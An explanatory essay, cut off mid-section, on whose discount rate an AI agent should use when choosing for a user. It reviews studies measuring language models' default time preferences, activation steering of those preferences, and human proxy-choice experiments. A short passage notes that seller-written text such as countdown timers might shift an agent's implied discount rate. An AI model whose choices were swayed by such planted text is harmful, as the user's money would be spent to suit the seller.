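# Whose discount rate should an AI agent apply when acting for a principal?

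## What a discount rate is and why an agent acting for someone needs one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as booking flights, canceling subscriptions, or moving money between accounts. The principal is the person who controls the agent and for whom it acts, usually the user in a consumer product. Many of these actions trade something now against something later. Paying off a debt early uses cash today but saves interest next year, and a cheaper fridge often costs more to run. To choose in such cases, an agent has to put some weight on the later amount, whether or not anyone told it how much. Economists describe that weight with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay.

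The study of how people make these trade-offs for themselves goes back to the Scottish economist John Rae in 1834. When an agent chooses for someone else, there is also the question of whose rate to use. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) write that whether a model has the right preference about timing is "ultimately an alignment question", meaning that it is part of the wider problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them.

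Suppose an agent handles the finances of a user who is owed a payment and can have $2,000 now or $2,600 in three years. The agent has to pick one, and the user has said nothing about timing. The later sum is 30% larger, which gives a break-even rate of about 8.7% a year, continuously compounded (9.1% if compounded annually). An agent with a lower discount rate waits for the $2,600, and one with a higher rate takes the $2,000.

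### From a rate to a weight

A discount factor is the weight given to a benefit that comes after a given delay, where 1 means the benefit counts as much as it would now. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Callender uses the example of Homer, who will give up a donut today only if he gets two tomorrow, so his factor for a one-day delay is 0.5. A discount function gives the factor for every possible delay, and economists mostly use one of three shapes.

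Exponential discounting takes off the same proportion in every period. With a rate r and a delay of t years, the factor is

D(t) = e^(−rt)

At 5% a year, the discount factor is 0.95 after one year, 0.86 after three and 0.61 after ten. Paul Samuelson brought this exponential form of discounting into mainstream economics in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, not to evidence that people behave that way.

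Mostly they don't. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, people named the later sum that would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a delay of one month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. Those answers imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Hyperbolic discounting builds in a rate that falls as the delay grows:

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

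With α at 0.25, the discount factor is 0.80 after one year, 0.57 after three and 0.29 after ten. The first year of waiting removes 20% of the value, while the tenth removes about 7% of what remained after nine.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta, keeps the exponential curve for later dates and adds a single drop at the start:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

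With β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95, the discount factors for the first three years are 0.67, 0.63 and 0.60. A β below 1 expresses present bias, which is extra weight on what happens immediately, beyond any steady discounting of later dates. A comparison of published studies by Frederick and colleagues gives this shape some support. Estimated rates fell as delays got longer, but when they excluded studies with delays of a year or less, they found no further decline.

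The choice of curve alone can determine whether the user prefers the $2,000. With δ at 0.95 and no present bias, the $2,600 is worth about $2,230 today, so the user prefers to wait. With β back at 0.7, it is worth about $1,560, so the user prefers the $2,000. A person with either of the non-exponential curves has no single discount rate, and may also switch from one option to the other as the dates approach. Calling such a person "a user who discounts at 30%" is shorthand for their average rate over the delay in question.

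### Other reasons to want the money sooner

Someone who prefers the $2,000 may care about the future as much as anyone else. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to value a later benefit less, and "time preference" only for wanting satisfaction sooner rather than later. This pure time preference is the discounting that remains after accounting for risk, inflation, interest and changed needs.

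These other reasons can produce a high discount rate even when the user has no pure time preference. Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and there is about one chance in six that the payer will go bankrupt within the three years, which is equivalent to a rate of about 6% a year. The combined rate is 9%, just over the break-even rate. The promise of $2,600 is then worth about $1,985 in today's money, so the user should take the $2,000.

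Interest is a slightly different reason, because it depends on what the user could do with the early money. At 4% a year, $2,000 in a savings account grows to about $2,255 in three years, so a user who doesn't need the cash before then has a reason to wait for the $2,600. But someone who picks $100 now over $200 in ten years may expect to earn more than 7% a year on the $100. A dollar may also do more good now than later, because rent is due on Friday or because the user expects a much better salary in three years.

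Researchers have trouble separating these motives even in controlled studies. Frederick and colleagues point to a 1989 study by Uri Benzion and two co-authors, in which participants imagined arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was temporarily short of funds. They then named the later payment that would make up for the delay, and their answers implied rates between 9% and 60% a year. But the participants had lived through three-digit inflation, and an institute that can't pay today may not pay in six months either. Frederick and colleagues think such worries might explain all of the measured discounting, leaving no pure time preference.

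An agent has two practical reasons to keep the motives separate. First, it can look up inflation, savings rates and perhaps the payer's credit record, but not the user's pure time preference. Second, it might otherwise count the same risk twice. If it infers a rate of 30% from the user's past choices, that rate probably already includes the user's doubts about being paid, so marking the $2,600 down further for the risk of default would count those doubts again.

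### Three candidate rates

The agent could use its model's default rate, which is the rate the model's choices imply when nobody has told it which rate to use. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) measured such rates by telling models that they were "making a choice for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum later, with no guidance about the user's patience. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-5 fitted a rate of 4.9% a year, and those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview fitted 11.3%. A default is attractive because it requires no input from the user and treats every user alike.

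The agent could instead apply the user's revealed rate, which is inferred from the user's own choices. The argument for this is that the money and the life are the user's, and the agent's job is to carry out the user's preferences. Callender sums up the usual attitude in rational choice theory to a high discount rate as "That's your business."

The remaining candidate is a normative rate, one that somebody defends as the rate a person ought to use, whatever they or the agent actually use. People who favour this think impatience is often a mistake, and that an agent shouldn't repeat its principal's mistakes. The economist W. S. Jevons held a strict version in 1871. As Callender recounts, he accepted that uncertainty is a good reason to discount a future pleasure, but thought that "time should have no influence". Others would defend a small positive rate, or the market interest rate.

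Governments prescribe rates of this kind for public projects. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, cites American guidance from 2023 that set a constant 2%, and a British schedule that starts at 3.5% and steps down for delays beyond 30 years. Officials chose those rates to weigh costs and benefits for a whole society over decades, so the 2% in the table below only stands in for a low normative rate. The table's two default rates are rounded from the GPT-5 and Gemini figures, and its user, who discounts at 30%, is hypothetical.

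| Rate the agent applies | Per year | Value today of $2,600 in three years | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default close to GPT-5's | 5% | $2,238 | Wait |
| A default close to Gemini 3 Pro Preview's | 11% | $1,869 | Take $2,000 now |
| The user's revealed rate | 30% | $1,057 | Take $2,000 now |
| A low normative rate | 2% | $2,449 | Wait |

The same user with the same offer gets a different result depending on which company's model the app uses. If the agent waits, a user who discounts at 30% gets something worth $1,057 to them instead of $2,000. The opposite error costs less here. If the agent takes the money now for a user who discounts at 2%, that user loses about $450 by their own reckoning.

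The agent at 11% and the user at 30% make the same choice in the table only because the offer's break-even rate is below both of their rates. If the later payment were $4,000, the break-even rate would be about 23%, so the agent would wait and the user would still take the $2,000. An agent can therefore match its user's choices for months without having the user's rate, and nothing will look wrong until an offer's break-even rate falls between the two.

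### Why "do what is best for me" leaves the rate open

Telling an agent to do what is best for the user is not enough to determine a discount rate. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) point out that economic decisions often have no single right answer for everybody, and the choice between a larger payoff and an earlier one is among their examples. "Best" might mean what the user wants today, what the user will be glad of in three years, or what a prudent adviser would pick, and each meaning implies its own rate. The agent also can't rely on a typical person's rate, because the published estimates that Frederick and colleagues collected range from minus 6% a year to infinity.

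Developers' instructions to their models leave the same gap. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to give "appropriate weight" to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without giving a figure. It also tells Claude to respect the user's right to decide matters within their own life. An agent could cite the first instruction to justify waiting and the second to justify taking the money. The gap is probably deliberate, because the document generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

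If the agent doesn't ask and the user hasn't fully specified their preferences, Fish and colleagues expect that the model may fall back on its own tendencies. They see the most danger when the user assumes that the model already shares their preferences. There is evidence that users do assume this. He and colleagues had 300 Americans make nine economic choices, including naming the smallest payment in 60 days that they would accept instead of 150 tokens (worth 15 cents) in 30 days. The participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

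In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the chatbot would choose as they had. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one's choices may be closer to the human average. The second pattern seems more likely to remain a problem, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same model. A user who discounts at 30% may well assume that the agent does too, and so see no reason to mention it.

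### Rates that nobody notices

The trade-off between $2,000 and $2,600 is explicit, but it is harder to see in much of what people hand over to an agent. For example, a subscription might cost $10 a month or $100 for a year paid up front. The annual plan is the better deal for anyone who keeps the subscription for all twelve months and discounts at less than about 41% a year. An agent that always picks the monthly plan to keep today's bill low is either applying a very high discount rate or betting that the user will cancel.

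Debt payments also imply a discount rate. If a credit card charges 20% a year and the agent makes only the minimum payment so that the user can spend more this month, it has treated spending now as worth at least 20% more than spending a year from now. The user can have a good reason for that, such as keeping a cushion against emergencies, but the instruction "pay my bills" doesn't include one. Choosing an insurance excess (the part of a claim the policyholder pays, called a deductible in the US) involves risk as well as timing, because a higher excess lowers the premium today but means a bigger bill if something goes wrong later.

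Economists have estimated people's discount rates from the household appliances they buy. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a machine that costs $100 more than a cheaper model but saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years. A buyer who is indifferent between the two has a discount rate of 15.1%, compounded yearly. Real purchases have implied rates of 17 to 20% for air conditioners, 102% for gas water heaters and 243% for electric ones. Impatience may not fully explain these rates, since some buyers don't know the running costs and others don't believe the promised savings. An agent can look up the running costs in seconds. If it infers from such purchases that its user discounts at 243%, it may be mistaking the user's lack of information for a preference.

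## The discount rates that AI models bring to the task

When an agent knows nothing about its user's patience, its choice between $2,000 now and $2,600 in three years depends on its model's default discount rate. The "Patience versus Impatience" test in *EconEvals* is probably the most careful attempt so far to measure such rates. Fish and colleagues ran it on 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

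### How the test works

Each prompt offers $100 for the user now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and asks the model to explain its choice. For each delay, the larger sum rises in small steps. For example, the one-month offers go from $100.10 to $105.00 in steps of ten cents, and the five-year offers go from $111 to $250 in whole dollars.

That makes 240 offers. Fish and colleagues put each one to the model 20 times, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. They swapped the order of the two options in half of the repetitions, in case the model favors whichever comes first.

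To turn the answers into a rate, take one delay and plot how often the model waits against the size of the later sum. A perfectly consistent chooser would never wait below some cut-off and always wait above it, so the plot would be a single step. For a yearly rate r, continuously compounded, and a delay of T years, the step comes at

X = 100 × e^(rT)

At 5%, that is $105.13 for a one-year delay and $128.40 for a five-year delay. Fish and colleagues tried every rate from 0% to 20%, in increments of 0.1 percentage points, and measured the gap between the model's actual curve and the step that each rate predicts. The model's implied rate is the one with the smallest average gap over the four delays.

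The reliability score is one minus that smallest gap. It is 1 for a model whose choices all fit a single rate and 0.5 for a model that chooses at random. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 0.80 or more, and GPT-5 scored 0.98, so the rates are more than noise, at least within this test.

### What the models chose

The implied rates run from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists nine of the 16 models. If a user could have $2,000 now, each model would wait three years only for a payment above the amount in the last column, which is calculated from the model's overall rate.

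| Model | Overall rate | One-month offers | Five-year offers | Reliability | Waits for more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 | $2,240 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 0.98 | $2,320 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.95 | $2,340 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.95 | $2,350 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 | $2,390 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 | $2,450 |
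| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 0.91 | $2,450 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 0.84 | $2,810 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.80 | $2,820 |

Fourteen of the 16 models have rates below the break-even rate of 8.7%, so by this measure they would wait for the $2,600. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take the $2,000.

Gemini's rate is less certain than it looks in the table because it depends so much on the delay. Many of the other models also had their highest rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for the inconvenience of arranging a later payment, and they note that other researchers have proposed hyperbolic discounting instead. Inconvenience alone could have a large effect with such small sums. For a $100 payment, someone who discounts at a steady 5% but also wants $1 for the trouble of waiting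 at all would appear to discount at about 17% over one month and 5.2% over five years.

Gemini's explanations fit this reading. Once in 20 tries, it turned down $105 in a month for $100 now. It wrote that the user might need cash for an emergency, the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 wasn't worth the mental effort. These are guesses about the user's life rather than pure time preference, and the one about effort should matter much less when the sum is $2,000. At the 9.0% rate Gemini showed on five-year offers, it would wait for anything above $2,620. That is only $20 more than the offer, so I'm not confident about which payment it would pick.

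Fish and colleagues treat such scores mainly as a way to rank models, and they leave open how far the percentages apply to other settings.

### When the user states a rate

Models readily replace their default discount rate with one the user specifies, so a model with a default of 11% will apply 3% if the user asks for it. In a second experiment, Fish and colleagues added a line to the prompt saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular annual interest rate. They tried every whole percentage from 1 to 20 and used only later sums close to the cut-off, where mistakes are easiest to make. All 15 models in this experiment chose correctly at least 94% of the time, and GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 100% after rounding.

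The user's name alone had very little effect on the discount rates that models applied. Fish and colleagues tested six models with 36 names, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in rates. Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied a slightly higher rate to users with typically female names (13.0%) than to those with typically male ones (12.3%). Few real offers would be decided differently because of a gap that small, but users would not expect any gap.

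### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

Hardly anyone will tell an app their discount rate as a continuously compounded interest rate. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and then request advice on spending and on investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

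The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year from age 22 until they die, by 90 at the latest. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The simulated person has an age, a job status, an income and some savings.
2. The program draws a prompt from a survey respondent in a similar position and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
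3. GPT-5.2 answers the prompt in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, translates the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four kinds of investment.
5. Chance decides what happens to the person's job, pay and investments, and the next year begins.

In one example, the simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The prompt came from someone who struggled to justify spending and wanted to go out more "without sacrificing my savings". GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing of perhaps 15 to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving for the year.

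Choukhmane and colleagues inferred a discount rate indirectly, using a life-cycle model, a standard economic model of a person who spreads spending over a lifetime to get the most satisfaction from it. They searched for the discount factor and degree of risk aversion that made people in the model build up wealth and hold stocks as GPT-5.2's followers did. The best-fitting yearly discount factor was 1.034.

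A factor above one means later satisfaction counts for more than the same satisfaction now. At 1.034 a year, a pleasure 30 years away counts about 2.7 times as much as one today. This factor is equivalent to a discount rate of about minus 3.3% a year.

This is compatible with the 4.9% that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-5, even setting aside that GPT-5.2 is a different model. Their rate applies to dollars, so it includes the interest the user could earn, the risk of not being paid and any other reason to prefer money sooner. The factor of 1.034 applies to satisfaction, after the life-cycle model has accounted for investment returns, uncertain income and the chance of dying, so it is closer to pure time preference. Someone with that factor could still choose $100 today over $101 next year, because a bank would pay them more than $1 in interest on the $100.

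The factor is so high because GPT-5.2 advises people to spend less than they earn throughout their working lives. People who follow this advice have more than $1 million by the time they retire at 65. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model might be allowing for bequests, although the prompts rarely mention them. Or it might deliberately recommend high savings because people tend to save less than advisers recommend.

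Another possible explanation for GPT-5.2's apparent patience is that it repeats common rules of thumb. In the simulation, 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended to retirees were at or below 4% of their assets, in line with a well-known rule among financial advisers. A model that repeats cautious rules will look very patient, whether or not it has anything like a preference about time.

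The effect of changing the prompt supports this more mundane reading. When the researchers replaced the survey prompts with a structured one, the estimated factor fell to 0.990, equivalent to a discount rate of about 1%. The structured prompt gave the model full details of the person's finances, but it also told the model to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. That instruction comes close to telling the model the answer economists would prefer, so 0.990 isn't obviously GPT-5.2's "real" preference either.

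### Where the advice helps and where it errs

For many people, following GPT-5.2's advice would be an improvement. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice had more than $10,000 by age 30, and they held mostly diversified funds. The advice also responded sensibly to what people wrote. For example, mentioning financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points.

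GPT-5.2 gives its worst advice when people most need money now. When a simulated job loss reduces income by about half, it tells people to cut their spending by a similar proportion, even if they have enough savings to avoid it. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls because people use the savings they built up for this purpose. People who follow GPT-5.2's advice also spend too little of their wealth in retirement. The structured prompt reduced both problems. These results assume that people follow the advice exactly, but real users may ignore much of it.

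The advice also varied with who had written the prompt. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to about 4.3% less cumulative saving and 5.7% less wealth at age 60. Women's prompts led to about 4.1% less wealth than men's, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks, so that difference reflects risk more than time preference. Across five runs of the same prompt, the recommended spending for the year typically had a standard deviation of about $3,200.

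These measurements lag behind the models people use, though Choukhmane and colleagues include one model from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its discount factor of 1.032 is almost the same as GPT-5.2's. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most patient of the three, with a discount factor of 1.054. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a larger model from the same family, was among the least patient in the test by Fish and colleagues. Both results can be right, since the tests used different models and different tasks. But an app developer who chose a model family because it was patient in one test could easily find it impatient in another.

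### Vague instructions and unstable preferences

Users are more likely to describe their patience in words than in percentages. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". They then gave each model a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment of about 20 cents, and the model named the choice at which it would switch to the later payment. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted their answers strongly in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, applied a higher discount rate when told to be future-oriented.

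GPT-4o did much better in the test by Fish and colleagues, getting 98% of the close choices right. A model can calculate with a percentage but not with "future-oriented". Fish and colleagues also let the models explain their choices, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues allowed only a single number. The two models that did well were both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. All 12 models are now old, and current ones may well handle the instruction better.

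Some small models don't discount in the usual direction. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Alibaba's Qwen3-4B a choice between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later. The model required less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a more normal pattern, though it barely discounted for short delays.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied another version of Qwen3-4B and gave language models a standard questionnaire for measuring discounting in people. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. In the hyperbolic formula with delays in days, the human α was about 0.013, which makes $100 in a month worth about $72 today. The models' values were below 0.005, which makes it worth at least $87. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter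 model more patient.

A model with a low discount rate may still plan badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models in the Claude family chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The task tests whether a model can respect a deadline, which has little to do with how patient it is, but an agent needs both patience and the ability to respect deadlines.

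### Finding time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce its choices about time. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers swapped some of these numbers between prompts to see which swaps changed the model's choice. This and several other methods pointed to the middle and upper layers. A simple classifier that used only the numbers in layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99% accuracy.

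They then tried to change the preference by adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer's output while the model was running. At layer 22, this made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, and subtracting the numbers instead shifted answers toward the short term. Scaling the numbers up further made the model's writing worse.

If this works in larger models, a developer could monitor a running agent's time preference and correct any drift. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it suggestive. The adjustment makes the model more or less patient, but nobody knows which setting corresponds to 5% a year. For models that already follow a stated percentage, writing the percentage in the prompt is much simpler.

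### Results about risk and inconvenience

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between portfolios with different expected returns and different amounts of risk. All 12 were averse to risk, and the most averse gave it nearly four times as much weight as the least averse. The choices involved no delay, so they don't imply a discount rate. But risk aversion can still affect how an agent handles delayed payments, because a promise of $2,600 in three years is risky as well as late. A risk-averse model might turn it down even if it isn't impatient.

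Two of their other results probably have counterparts in choices over time, though this is not certain. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. The researchers could also set a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, toward two different levels of risk aversion, its choices closely matched both targets.

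Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six older models how much a user should get for putting up with various discomforts. For an hour in a waiting room, the price ranged from €0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are prices for inconvenience, not payments that grow with delay, so they can't meaningfully be converted into a yearly discount rate. But an agent makes this sort of trade-off when it books a cheaper flight with a long layover.

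The prices also changed with the wording and language of the question. When the user asked in the first person, Claude's price fell to €6.74 and DeepSeek's more than doubled. Llama 3.3's price was about €1 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Most of the models even undervalued or turned down some offers of money for no inconvenience, and when the researchers asked why, they often answered that the offer looked suspicious. Those models are at least a year and a half old, so the prices are out of date, but checking whether a new model gives similar answers in different languages is still a good test.

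### The discount factor in training is something else

Readers who know some machine learning may suspect that a model's default rate comes from the discount factor in its training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a numerical reward for how well it did, often uses such a factor. Textbooks call it γ (gamma), and the model learns to maximize

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

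where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps. This has the same form as exponential discounting, which is where the confusion starts. But a step here is a step in the task, such as writing a word or clicking a button, and the reward is a grade for the model's work. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. Those 100 steps may take two seconds.

Suppose a model in training advises a user to wait three years for $2,600 rather than take $2,000 now. A grader scores the advice as soon as the model has written it, so the model gets its reward then, not three years later. Advice to take the $2,000 would be about as long, so its reward would arrive after about as many steps, and the discount factor γ would shrink both rewards about equally. If the grader prefers patient advice, the model learns to give it, whatever the value of γ.

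The two factors can coincide in a special case. A developer could train an agent in a simulated economy where each step is a month and the reward is the user's spending in that month. A γ of 0.99 would then discount that spending at about 12% a year, and the developer would have chosen a discount rate for the user, perhaps without noticing. General-purpose chatbots don't learn to give financial advice this way. Their default discount rates more likely come from the advice in their training text and what graders reward, though the studies above don't identify the source of any particular rate.

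### Should the agent use its own rate?

A developer could let the agent use its model's default discount rate for everyone. One argument for this is that the rate is predictable. A tester can measure it before release, and the discount rates implied by GPT-5's choices stayed between 4.7% and 5.4% at all four delays. Users would know what to expect and could override the rate if they didn't like it.

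Another argument for a fixed rate is that it is harder to manipulate. If an agent learns its rate from the user's behavior, anyone who can influence that behavior can also influence the agent. A shop could tempt a user into buying at a few flash sales, and the agent might infer that the user is impatient and start accepting expensive credit.

A model's default discount rate can change when the model is updated. The rate rose from 5.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and fell from 11.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% in Claude 4 Sonnet. An app that moved from one of these models to its successor could change its answer on the $2,600 even though nothing in the user's life had changed.

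Defaults can also be manipulated. In the experiments by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini favored earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster. Tak and colleagues found that prompting a model to feel even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all. That result is about risk, but it shows how much a few words can change a model's choice. A shopping agent reads a lot of text written by sellers. Nobody has shown that a countdown timer or a warning about rising prices shifts an agent's discount rate, but both are obvious things for a seller to try.

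Both arguments support using a fixed rate, but that rate doesn't have to come from the model. A developer could write "use 5% a year" into the agent's instructions, and the results from Fish and colleagues suggest that most models would follow it almost perfectly. The rate would stay the same when the model was updated, and users could see and change it.

Other people can exploit even a fixed discount rate if they know it. Suppose a company owes a user $2,000 and knows that the user's agent discounts at 4.9%. The agent will accept any payment above about $2,100 in a year, so the company offers $2,110. If the user has $2,000 of credit card debt at 20%, waiting costs them about $400 in interest to gain $110. An agent that knew about the debt should refuse, but one that applies the same rate to everyone has no reason to ask about it. Buchanan and Foster add that when many people delegate to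 the same model, its preferences start to affect whole markets.

The main objection to the agent's own rate is that the agent bears none of the consequences. If it waits for the $2,600 and the user can't pay the rent, the user has to move. A person's discount rate reflects things such as their debts, age, job and dislike of waiting, none of which a model has. Its 4.9% is a pattern in its answers, and would be the same if every user were about to retire or be evicted. A human who chooses for a stranger doesn't bear the consequences either, but has at least had to wait for money before.

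Even if a model turned out to have real preferences about time, they would concern its own future, and the law generally expects someone who acts for another person to put that person's interests first.

One possible defense of GPT-5.2's extreme thrift is that most people save too little and would be better off following its advice. The simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues give that view some support. This is an argument for a normative rate, because it depends on what saving does for the user, regardless of where the advice comes from.

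## How people choose when the consequences fall on someone else

In a proxy choice, one person decides and another lives with the consequences. Grandparents make proxy choices when they give savings bonds instead of cash, as do managers who set deadlines for their teams and adult children who run the finances of parents who no longer can. Researchers study these decisions by asking people to make the same choices about timing for themselves and for someone else.

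The results matter for AI agents because human helpers are the obvious standard of comparison. During training, language models may also have picked up human habits of choosing for others. But it isn't clear what those habits are, because several experiments found that people are more patient for others than for themselves, and several found the opposite.

### Experiments that found more patience

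Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, asked 70 undergraduates at two British universities 450 questions about imaginary money. A typical question was whether the participant's cousin should accept $600 now or wait a year for $1,000. In other questions, the recipient was the participant, a closer relative, a best friend or a stranger.

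In Ziegler and Tunney's study, participants discounted most steeply for themselves, less steeply for more distant relatives, and least steeply for strangers. Best friends were an exception, as participants treated them much like themselves or their close family. The trend from self to stranger was modest, accounting for about 9% of the relevant variation. Ziegler and Tunney report this figure as 0.91, but their test statistic gives 0.09, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

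The word "should" may also have affected the answers, because participants were saying what a cousin ought to do rather than guessing what the cousin would want. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of the discount rates people think others should use than of how well people choose on others' behalf.

*Discounting for You, Me and We* (Shapiro, 2010) studied 176 members, mostly women, of a microfinance cooperative in Ahmedabad, India. Participants chose between a payment of 10 to 100 rupees (about 20 cents to $2) and a larger one that came one or four weeks later. They chose alone for themselves, alone for a randomly chosen partner, jointly with that partner, and jointly in a group of four. Shapiro then drew one choice at random and paid it out in real money.

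The average weekly discount factor was about 0.83, so 100 rupees in a week were worth about 83 today. Nobody can discount money at that rate for long, since 100 rupees in a year would be worth less than a hundredth of a rupee today, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the level. Choices for a partner implied a weekly factor about 2 percentage points higher than choices for oneself, and choices in groups of four about 4 points higher. The effect was clearer when one of the payments was immediate. For partners, it wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

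De Oliveira and Jacobson (2021), in *(Im)patience by proxy*, review other experiments with similar results. Pronin and colleagues (2008) found that people made more patient decisions about money for others than for themselves. Howard (2013) found that people discounted payments to a charity less than payments to themselves.

Albrecht and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2011 while they chose between sums of money for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. The scans showed activity associated with emotion and reward when impatient participants chose for themselves, but not when they chose for the stranger. The evidence from the choices themselves was mixed, so the experiment is better evidence of what people feel when they choose for others than of what they pick.

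### Experiments that found less patience

De Oliveira and Jacobson's own experiment had the opposite result. They recruited 220 students in pairs of friends and gave them a deliberately pointless job, copying out passages about Oregon's highway commission without any typing errors. Each student could do 60 minutes of this on the day, or postpone some or all of it to a session six weeks later. Depending on the rate offered, each postponed minute became anywhere from half a minute to four minutes of work in the later session.

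Students made ten of these choices for themselves and ten for either their friend or a stranger. A draw from a bingo cage decided which choice counted. Their pay was fixed, so the choices affected only how long they worked and when.

Students who knew nothing about the recipient's patience assigned others 2.1 fewer minutes of work that day than they assigned themselves. The gap was about 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers, although this difference could be due to chance. Postponing a chore is the impatient choice, so these students were less patient for others than for themselves, and they postponed more of the work than the recipients would have.

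Decisions about payoffs provide similar evidence. In *Time preferences in decisions for others*, Rau (2021) found that people chose more impatiently for others than for themselves. Rau attributes the change to the altruistic participants, who gave more weight to early consumption when they were responsible for someone else, so the added impatience may reflect kindness rather than indifference.

In most of these experiments, participants give up nothing by being generous with someone else's outcome. In *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), they had to give something up when they chose for another person. On average, participants were again more impatient for others than for themselves, and also more averse to risk. This design identified selfish participants whom the usual method often misses, and even unselfish participants behaved differently when they had something to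 lose.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *The Self–Other Decision Effect in Intertemporal Choice*, asked 95 Chinese students to imagine a break from a period of hard study, with a choice between one day of activities tomorrow and two days in a week's time. Of the 45 students who chose for themselves, 15 took the single day, compared with 30 of the 50 who chose for a friend.

This apparent large increase in impatience may have little to do with time preference. In a follow-up experiment with 102 students, those choosing for a friend rated one day off as a bigger benefit than two. Zhao and colleagues think these students were more aware of the study time that a break uses up. Someone who thinks a friend should take less time off will choose the single day whether it comes tomorrow or next month.

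### Planning ahead and choosing on the day

The experiments so far mostly measure overall patience. In *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, Kölle and Wenner (2021) separated overall patience from present bias. They brought 240 participants to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. The task, again a tedious one, was to convert eight-letter words into numbers.

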